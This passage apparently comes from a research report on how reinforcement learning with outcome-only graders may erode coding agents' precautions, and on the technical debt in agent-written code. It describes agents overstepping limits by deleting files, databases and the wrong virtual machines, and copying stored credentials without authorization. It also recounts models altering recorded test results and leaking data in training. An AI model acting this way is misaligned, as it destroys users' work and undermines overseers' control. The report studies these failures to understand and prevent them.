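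So a length penalty can matter most on tasks the agent has already mastered. Groups of attempts at these tasks would otherwise produce no update, but with the penalty the agent learns from length alone, and it can still shorten its work by dropping precautions.

Developers have sensible reasons to penalize length. Reflection subtracted a penalty for long final answers because the model that graded them tended to give longer responses higher scores. In that case the penalty offset the grader's bias toward length, so the net effect on any habit depends on both. Pressure to be brief also discourages some side effects. An agent that sends a payment request twice, or publishes a changelog nobody asked for, uses a step that earns no reward. The pressure is most likely to erode precautions that take time and seldom change the result.

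### What happens to values left out of the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result about competition of this kind. They describe the state of the world as a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, each attribute has a minimum, and increasing any of them uses up limited resources. An agent maximizes a continuous objective that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. They show that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum in that state.

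To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum in the optimal state. The agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state wasn't optimal after all. For example, if an agent has 40 steps to divide between work and checks, and each extra step of work raises its reward, the optimum is 40 steps of work and no checks.

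The theorem explains why a small conflict can end in a total loss rather than a compromise. A person would stop at five checks if a sixth would prevent very little harm, but an objective that leaves out harm has no such stopping point. The theorem assumes that all omitted values compete for resources, so it doesn't prove that every omitted value suffers. An agent fixing the bug gains nothing by deleting the results directory unless the disk is full. The files then compete with the work for space, and deleting them might be the quickest way to get the tests to run.

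Real training doesn't fully meet its other assumptions either. Training stops long before it reaches an optimum, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits optimization further. Many precautions also help with the task rather than only taking effort away from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the agent's objective over time. For example, a developer who notices halfway through training that the model is skipping checks can add a grader for damage before the model loses the habit of checking.

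### Rewarding a word by mistake

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a grader makes random errors and when it makes systematic ones, which depend on the question or on what the model wrote. A model can learn to trigger or avoid only the systematic errors.

If success means fixing the bug without doing damage, passing an attempt that fixes the bug but wipes a directory is a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls such an undeserved pass exploitable when the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. For training to reinforce carelessness, the harmful attempts must also score better than what the agent would otherwise have done. Wiping an unrelated directory doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't make the fix any more likely to pass.

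The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so Egashira and colleagues always knew the right answer. With an accurate grader, their two models improved from about 20 percent correct to 90 percent. When the researchers added moderate random errors to the grading, the models learned more slowly but reached almost the same accuracy. In other runs, the grader gave full reward to any answer that contained a certain word, even if the sum was wrong.

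The choice of word greatly affected accuracy, because the models learned the way of answering that went with the rewarded word as well as the word itself. When the word was "Certainly", they learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, and their accuracy leveled off below that of models trained with an accurate grader. When it was "python", they learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, and their accuracy fell to near zero.

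To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call the conditional advantage of a phrase:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain phrase t

Here A*(y) is how much better or worse an output would score than its group under a perfect grader. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, each of which had appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the model's outputs before training. The more common phrases caused a collapse if they tended to appear with wrong answers and a plateau if they tended to appear with right ones. Less common phrases could still spread if they tended to appear with right answers, but faded if they tended to appear with wrong ones, even though the grader would have rewarded them.

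For careless habits, this suggests that the starting model matters as well as the grader. A harmful shortcut may disappear without anybody penalizing it if the model rarely takes it and it usually comes with failed work. But the comparison is loose, because the word guaranteed full reward in these experiments, whereas a careless agent still has to pass the tests.

Grading errors that fail good work can train a model out of a habit with little lasting effect on its score. In one experiment, the grader rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas. The models stopped using the format, then went on to reach a similar final accuracy. If a test system wrongly failed attempts that took time to make a backup, the agent might likewise learn to stop making backups while its pass rate recovered. A developer watching only the pass rate would see only a slow start.

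Egashira and colleagues also used an accurate grader every few updates. Using it for even one update in ten was mostly enough to restore accuracy in the runs that had leveled off. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers, because the accurate grader scored only the sum and neither rewarded nor penalized the word. Similarly, occasional expert reviews of an agent's patches could improve the patches but leave careless deletions as common as before.

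Undeserved rewards don't always change what a model does. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that a coding test suite had rewarded but a stricter one rejected. About 48 percent were really wrong, and the rest included correct programs that a faulty test had rejected. Even so, the paper concludes that the model hadn't learned to exploit the weak tests. Showing that training reinforced a harmful behavior therefore requires evidence that the reward made it more common, not just that some harmful attempts were rewarded.

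### Harmful code during training

The same problem affects the most alarming figures in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *The Missing Half* (2026). They trained models on ordinary programming problems, rewarding code that passed the tests, and added background stories to the instructions. In one story, a developer named Bob worries that another team's new model, stored in a certain file, will make his work worthless. Some models wrote code that solved the problem and also deleted the file. Others changed recorded test results or sent confidential plans to a competitor.

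Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4 percent of training runs when the instructions contained only a story and no suggestion of what to do. Three models that reasoned before answering did something harmful in about 3 to 28 percent of runs.

These figures are the percentages of runs with at least one harmful act. Suppose each run has 640 attempts, from 20 updates with 32 attempts each. A model that misbehaved in one attempt out of 500, and never changed, would be counted as harmful in about 72 percent of runs. The researchers also stopped each run as soon as they detected a harmful act, so the figures can't show whether training made such acts more common. They do show that a model can do real damage during training, which is a good reason to isolate it.

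Zhang and colleagues tracked the share of harmful attempts over 60 updates in one case, where the instructions explicitly told Llama to leak data. When only working code was rewarded, the share dropped quickly and then stayed low, though not at zero. Llama tended to write the leak instead of a solution, so harmful attempts usually failed the tests, and the reward discouraged leaks even though it didn't measure them.

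The share of harmful attempts rose when the researchers added a second reward for following instructions, but that reward directly favored the harm. A judge gave 10 points to code that carried out the hidden instruction and also attempted the programming problem, 7 to code that carried out the instruction but failed to solve the problem, and only 4 to code that just solved the problem. The result clearly shows that training reinforced the harmful attempts, but not that it can do so by accident.

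Zhang and colleagues point out that a more capable model might fit the leak into a working solution and so avoid the drop in reward. That seems right, so the same reward can discourage a harm in a weak model but not in a strong one. The reward would encourage the harm only if causing it also brought some benefit, such as a saved step or a higher pass rate.

Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints also shows that whether training rewards carelessness depends on what else the model can do. Their model learned to follow hints that were right half the time, but not hints that were right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options. Following the hints that were right half the time presumably earned more reward because the small model was bad at arithmetic. A model that could do the sums reliably would lose reward by following the same hints.

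### Which habits to expect

Applied to the examples so far, this reasoning gives rough predictions for a grader that checks only the requested result.

| Habit | Effect on the reward | Likely push from training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping an unrelated directory | None, apart from the extra step | Neutral, or down if steps cost reward |
| Sending a payment request twice | None, apart from the extra step | Neutral, or down if steps cost reward |
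| Leaving database connections open | Tests pass either way | Neutral, or up if closing them takes extra work |
| Deleting without looking first | Saves a step | Up if steps are scarce or cost reward |
| Processing a return without asking the customer to confirm | Saves a turn | Up if turns are scarce or cost reward |
| Deleting a backup when the disk is full | Lets the task finish | Up |
| Flooding a small website with requests | Collects more prices | Up |
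| Editing code without reading it | Fails tests more often | Down |

Training mostly neither rewards nor penalizes unneeded actions, while skipped precautions and harmful shortcuts are the most likely to spread. These predictions cover only reward's direct effect on each habit, and training could still change any of them indirectly through shared parameters.

Developers can check such predictions from their own training records. For each task, they can compare the average reward of attempts that include a habit with that of attempts that don't. This resembles conditional advantage, but uses the reward the agent actually received. The comparison has to stay within each task, because an agent may check more often on hard tasks, which would make checking look worse than it is. Someone also has to identify the careless attempts, which requires a record of what the agent did as well as whether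 its tests passed.

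## Coding agents that finish the task and destroy data

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is the best public test of the argument so far. OpenAI noticed that the models behind it tended to destroy one kind of data, trained them not to, and kept testing for the problem in later models. Then, in July 2026, users of a newer model began losing other kinds of data.

### Training a model to leave a user's edits alone

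GPT-5-Codex, an earlier model, sometimes responded to a failed edit by deleting the whole file and creating it again, according to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which reports on an investigation of user complaints. This normally produces the correct file, but an interruption between the two steps leaves the user with no file. If the second step works, a test of the finished code can't distinguish an attempt that took this risk from one that didn't.

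OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they ran into edits the user had made during the task. A likely reason is that agents usually train alone. If a file in a training container changes unexpectedly, the agent's own earlier commands probably changed it. Restoring the old version is a sensible fix there, but on a shared computer it deletes somebody else's work.

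To address this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the training environment. During reinforcement learning, this "user model" made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned reward if it did not revert them. This brought the harm inside the training environment, where a grader could score it. Because the edits were planted, the grader could check for those specific edits, which avoids most of the difficulty of writing a frame condition. The bonus only had to exceed the reward the agent gained by reverting. For instance, if reverting raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, a bonus of 0.05 would have been enough.

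OpenAI also added instructions to Codex telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, so any improvement users saw could come from the instructions as well as the training.

The same system card warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that wipe data. OpenAI had therefore identified the broader hazard five months before the July deletions, but the training it describes covers only the user's edits. Before training can penalize a known harm, someone has to build the environment and write the check.

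### Scores on the hazard that OpenAI trained against

OpenAI tests for this problem by placing a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checking whether they are still intact after the run. An agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing, so a second score counts only runs that also complete the task correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both scores for GPT-5.5 and for the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the flagship.

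| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's first score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote protected data about 40 percent more often than GPT-5.5 did (in 17 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent). The planted conflicts make these runs far more hazardous than ordinary work, so neither figure shows how often users lose data.

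The comparison may be unfair to Sol. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. If GPT-5.5 was scored with those instructions, the two models might be equally careful without them.

A grader that checked only task completion would give full reward to runs that complete the task and also destroy data, so the share of such runs would be the most useful number for the argument. For Sol, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 17 percent. Readers could calculate it if the plain completion rate were published next to the combined score.

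### The wrong three virtual machines

OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave when OpenAI staff used it for coding. It took records of real internal sessions, run with GPT-5.5 or an early version of Sol, and had both models continue from the same points. Another model simulated the computer's responses to the agent's commands, using a copy of the code and the log of the original session. A monitor then judged the agent's written reasoning in the final turn and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

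Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, which makes the simulated result more credible. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent.

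In one real session, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone, and stopped after the user objected.

A task grader could easily have passed this attempt. A script that checked for the three named machines only where Sol had looked would have found none and might have recorded them as deleted. A more thorough script might have found them elsewhere and failed the attempt, but only because the task was unfinished. To penalize the loss itself, the grader would need to check the machines that nobody had mentioned.

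In another session, Sol took a shortcut that helped it finish its task, whereas killing processes and removing code on the wrong machines did not. The user had asked Sol to keep a data-processing pipeline running, and one job couldn't read its cloud files. Without the user's authorization, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied access tokens to the machine that needed them and restarted the job. A grader that checked only whether the job was running would reward the shortcut, so this is the kind of behavior that outcome-based training is most likely to reinforce.

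OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding mostly to eagerness to finish and to a loose reading of instructions, where the model assumes it may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. An agent could learn that assumption from graders that check only whether it fulfilled the request and left a short list of protected items alone, because in training it can change anything else without penalty. It could also learn the assumption in other ways, and OpenAI describes how the model reasons but not where that reasoning came from.

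Sol does much better where OpenAI has written a policy and trained the model to follow it. In tests of whether it asks for confirmation while operating a computer, it scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. This contrast is consistent with agents being careful about what someone checks. But the model's instructions in those tests included the confirmation policy, while the user with the virtual machines had presumably not thought to write one.

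### The July deletions

Developers began posting about lost files soon after Sol's general release. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several of these reports. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, said that Sol wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked.

A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. His report comes closest to the case of an agent that fixes a bug and wipes a results directory. If a trainer had extracted the finished patch and tested it in a fresh container, the attempt would have received full reward.

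Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, looked into what he called a handful of reports of deletions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky commands. He said the model tried to change the HOME setting to define a temporary directory, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted HOME itself.

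On Macs and Linux machines, the HOME variable stores the location of the user's home directory, which holds most of their personal files. Programmers sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder so that a program they are testing can't clutter the real home directory. Suppose an agent does this and then opens a new command session, where HOME has its usual value again. If the agent then tries to clean up by deleting the folder HOME points to, it deletes the user's files.

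The same mistake in a training container might do no noticeable damage, because the home directory there may contain only a few settings files. If the code is in another folder, the patch survives and the tests pass, but if it is in the home directory, the agent destroys its own work and the attempt fails. Whether training ever penalized this mistake may therefore depend on where the developer happened to put the code.

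Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover every case. Lemos's database disappeared because the model chose to run a destructive test, and Sol ran its cleanup on the wrong three virtual machines because it guessed at names. Fixing the HOME mistake wouldn't prevent these errors of judgment.

### What OpenAI changed

In the statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said such incidents happen "extremely rarely" but that Codex shouldn't behave this way even with full access. OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions, steering users toward safer permission settings, and adding safeguards to the software that runs the model's commands.

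Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists the later fixes. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system settings such as HOME for temporary work, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added reinforcement learning to reduce destructive behavior. OpenAI had taken the same approach to training in February, when it found a harm during use and then trained against it.

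Retraining takes longer than changing instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, states that Codex was still using the July versions of Sol and Luna on August 6. So for at least the first three weeks after Sottiaux's statement, Codex users depended on new instructions and outside checks.

Reports of damage continued after GPT-5.6. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger blamed the newer GPT-6 Sol for losses of more than $10,000. (Systemd starts and manages services on many Linux machines.) In this case, a grader could easily have caught the damage with a simple test of whether the services came back after the reboot. We can't tell from one user's report whether the fixes made such mistakes less common.

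### Losses with other models

According to the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, a coding agent running a Claude model deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and its backups. A grader that checked only the staging environment would have missed the loss.

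In an earlier case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. According to Claude's own diagnosis, quoted by Willison (2025), the command listed three project folders to delete (tests, patches and plan), followed by "~/", which is shorthand for the entire home directory. The command would pass a check that the three folders were gone, but it would fail a check that the rest of the project still worked if the project was in the home directory, as it often is on a personal computer.

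In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was making a routine backup when it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. A grader that only checked for a backup file might have missed the deletion, but comparing the backup with the original files would have revealed it.

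That same month, Claude deleted a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes the cause as a collision between variables, which sounds much like the HOME mistake. Most graders that checked whether the safeguard worked would have caught this failure.

A fairly ordinary grader would have penalized some of these losses. It would most reliably catch damage that also destroyed the requested work, and would be most likely to miss damage to a separate machine, database or folder.

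None of these reports gives a rate of data loss. To calculate one, we'd need to know how many sessions ran with similar access and how many of those lost data without anyone posting about it. The attention a report gets doesn't show how common these losses are either. According to an article listed in the AI Incident Database, Shumer's post was viewed 4.5 million times, but it concerned only one computer. People are also more likely to report sudden, visible losses than less obvious harms, such as code that passes its tests and causes trouble months later.

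But even a low rate can matter. Suppose an agent makes one destructive mistake per million commands and uses 400 commands per task. It will make one such mistake in about 2,500 tasks. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks would include no such mistakes about two times in three. But a training run of 100 million attempts would include about 40,000, so training could discourage them if the grader penalized them.

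### What might have caused the deletions

The simplest explanation is that the models made a mistake, which is compatible with a cause in training. People have wiped their own disks with the same commands, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have confused a temporary folder with a real one, so the error isn't specific to one company's training. But a mistake like this does damage only if nothing catches it in time. An agent that habitually printed the value of HOME before deleting that directory would rarely lose anyone's files, and the check takes only one step. Reinforcement learning tends to weaken such habits when steps are scarce and nobody grades the damage.

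The mistakes did so much damage because the agents ran without a sandbox. By default, Codex runs commands on a user's computer inside a sandbox that limits file edits to the current project. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox. This is a strong practical reason to avoid full access, but it doesn't show that full access makes a model more careless. Inside the sandbox, the same bad command would fail, and nobody would post about it. OpenAI could find out by comparing how often the model tries to delete something outside the project in each mode, counting the attempts that the sandbox blocks. If the rates are the same, the sandbox reduces the damage but not the number of attempts.

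OpenAI suspects that persistence is part of the cause. It found that Sol kept going longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest levels of reasoning effort, which OpenAI's staff use widely, and that instructions emphasizing persistence could make the misbehavior worse. A persistent agent could cause more harm per task just by running more commands. It might also try riskier commands after safe ones fail, as when Sol couldn't find the three machines and picked others. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by measuring destructive actions per command at each level of effort. If the rate stayed constant, longer sessions alone would explain the added harm.

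Training could easily make an agent persistent, since giving up on a hard task usually earns no reward. If the agent then causes harm because it keeps trying, reinforcement learning has contributed to the harm even though it never rewarded the damage. Persistence is also useful to users, so developers can't just train it away.

The harms may have lain outside the training environment, which is the explanation closest to this report's argument. A disposable container has no family photos, live customer database or colleague's half-finished work. An agent trained there could learn that deleting things does little harm, or it could start with cautious habits and lose them because nothing in the container maintains them. The March-to-August user reports fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that was never cautious. One report predates GPT-5.6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical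 Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of a GPT-5.4 model asked it to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and lost about 700 GB from across the drive. That counts against any explanation that depends only on what changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) raises the possibility that careless behavior comes from models wrongly believing they are in a toy environment. Sol's written reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring more often than GPT-5.5's on a set of evaluations, but almost never did so in the simulated deployments. An explicit belief of that kind is therefore unlikely to have caused the misbehavior in those simulations. The model could still carry over a habit formed in disposable containers without writing down a reason for it.

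OpenAI could test for this habit by running the same model in two sets of containers, one nearly empty and one filled with realistic personal files and databases. If the model deletes as freely in both, it isn't adjusting to what it might destroy. OpenAI could also search its training records for attempts that deleted a home directory and check whether they earned more reward than other attempts at the same tasks.

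Neither test would show where the habit began. To find out, OpenAI could give the same hazardous tasks to versions of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning. If the rate of destructive commands rose steadily through training, that would be good evidence that training caused the habit. A flat rate would suggest that the model already had the habit and that training failed to remove it.

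A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, in containers filled with files worth protecting. The grader would give the first copy zero reward if it damaged those files, and ignore such damage by the second. The difference between the copies would show how much the missing penalty matters for those files. It would not show whether the first copy would also be more careful with a database it had never seen in training.

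## Code that passes its tests and causes trouble later

A coding agent can submit a change that works today but makes the software harder to fix, extend or secure. This damage can take months to appear, so it is harder to notice than a wiped home directory. As such changes accumulate, they create extra work that someone eventually has to do, which programmers call technical debt.

### How the cost escapes the tests

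Suppose an agent adds a second currency to an online shop by copying the 60-line price calculation and editing a few lines of the copy. The code passes every test. A year later the tax rate changes, somebody updates only one of the two versions, and the shop charges half its customers the wrong tax. A single shared calculation would have prevented this and passed the same tests.

Both versions pass tests of the shop's behavior on the first day, because both charge the right prices. The harm depends on a later change that nobody has requested yet. Training also usually starts each task from a fixed version of the code, so the agent never has to build on its own copy. Even if it did, the penalty would fall on the later attempt, as with the backup that Monday's agent deleted. If writing the shared version takes extra steps, training may favor the copy.

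*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a task to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen.

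A grader can catch this by reading the code instead of running it. The maintainer who set the task required code to use the function properly in order to pass, which is a forecast of the kind described earlier.

### What reviewers reject

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, has twice compared test results with the judgment of human reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' main code.

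| Problem found by reviewers | Share of the 11 failing submissions | Share of the 4 passing submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission. Some of that work is cosmetic, but inadequate tests matter more because the next person who breaks the feature gets no warning.

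Apart from the core function, the problems were about as common in passing submissions as in failing ones, which suggests that training on the tests would leave them about as common rather than make them worse. But only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the rates for that group.

METR (2026) ran a larger study with actual maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software issues. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

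The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human changes, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Their reasons included failing to fix the reported issue, breaking other code, and poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. Only poor quality mainly causes problems later; the other two are faults in how the software behaves now, which better tests could have caught. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly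 in quality.

The maintainers judged the tasks under somewhat artificial conditions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as human contributors usually do. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their verdicts more lenient than usual. The study is still strong evidence that passing the tests and being fit to merge are different things, because the same changes were graded by both the tests and the maintainers.

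### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own code, which tests for trouble that reviewers can only predict. In each of its 36 programming problems, an agent writes a program from scratch, then extends it several times as new requirements are added, for a total of 196 steps across the benchmark. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the tool in the first step has a lot to rewrite in the second.

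Each step starts in a fresh container with only the agent's code carried over, and the agent never sees the tests. The tests check only the program's outward behavior, so the agent can organize the code in any way.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. To calculate erosion, they gave each function f a mass:

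mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. For example, a program might have one 100-line function of complexity 16 and four 16-line functions of complexity 5. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or about 0.67.

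Erosion increased in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Over the course of a problem, the pass rate on core tests, which cover the explicit requirements, dropped from 64.6 percent to 35.5 percent, while the cost per step more than doubled. None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test.

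The experiment doesn't establish that the messy code caused the later failures. The later requirements may have been harder. The strictest score also requires every earlier test to keep passing, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. A better-controlled experiment would give some agents a well-organized program at the last step and others the program an agent had written, then compare their results.

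Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects as a human comparison. The table shows these projects alongside two families of models. A step counts as fully solved only if all its tests pass, including those from earlier steps.

| Code written by | Steps fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
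| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Human projects | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Every model's code was more tangled and repetitive than the average human project's. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code as in the human projects. That figure is less convincing, because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human commit (a saved set of changes) may alter a few lines of a large, old one. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of the human projects.

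### Merged code, months later

Several studies have followed AI-written code after real projects merged it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written ones. Humans made more than half of the fixes to the agents' code.

The gap in bug fixes opened almost immediately after merging and then stayed about the same, so the measured damage doesn't seem to keep growing for months. Much of it might show up within a few weeks, which is still far later than the tests at the end of a training task.

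*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) is more favorable to the agents. It followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days and found that none of the five agents studied created more upkeep per changed line than human contributors in the same projects. Claude Code had the lowest figure, a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for humans. Maintainers reversed changes by Codex about half as often as human changes, but those by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often.

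These findings can both be right, because one is based only on bug fixes and the other on later changes of every kind, including new features. Dividing by the size of the change can also make an agent that writes too much code look better. If a 100-line version of a feature and a padded 200-line version each need 10 lines of later repairs, the first scores 0.10 per line and the second scores 0.05. But padding can't explain the whole result, because files touched by Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had less later activity even before it was divided by the size of the change.

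Little activity might mean that the code is good, that nobody uses it, or that nobody has found the flaw. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by looking for flaws directly. It runs automatic code analysis on AI-written commits, then checks whether each problem remains in the project's latest version.

Findings also depend on which files a study examines and when. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that people and agents later edited newly added files more often when an agent had written them. In one case, a project removed an agent's new function two days after adding it. But *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), which looked only at changes meant to make software faster, found that agents and humans had similar effects on maintainability. About 40 percent of the agents' changes and 42 percent of the humans' increased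 average complexity, although the agents' largest increases were bigger. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reviews this research and argues that such measurement choices determine what studies conclude.

Most of these studies examine only merged code, so they can miss the worst of what agents write. But merging can involve little scrutiny. In the study of speed improvements, which also covered unmerged changes, projects merged 57 percent of the agents' changes, and the median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes. None of the studies can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because agents and humans differ in many other ways, including which tasks people give them.

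### How current models score

Newer models do better by maintainers' standards but still fall well short. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is the second version of the benchmark with the warning function. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the remaining criteria add to the score.

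The original version's grader checks more than the software's behavior. It runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. It limits which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may add, and it uses a language model to review the change for poor design. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

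Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5 percent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a November comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1 percent. The models ran at different effort settings, so small gaps between them mean little.

A change that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so Fable's average score of 49.1 percent is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The share that passed every blocking criterion must be at least that high, so at most about half of Fable's attempts failed one. Some of those failures were presumably ordinary bugs rather than code that would cause trouble later.

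For comparison, OpenAI reports that leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, which grades code only by running tests. The tasks differ, so grading explains only part of the gap between 80 and 49 percent. OpenAI also found flaws in SWE-Bench Pro's tests.

FrontierCode's criteria could serve as a reward. The 40 hours go into writing each task, and the finished criteria can then grade any number of attempts automatically. A developer would still need many such tasks, and their criteria would cover only the problems that maintainers foresee. Maintainers can also miss problems in code they review. While auditing the tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already merged.

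### Limited skill, missing context or missing penalty

Agents might write code like this because nothing in training penalizes it. Alternatively, they may be unable to write better code, or may lack information about what a project's maintainers want.

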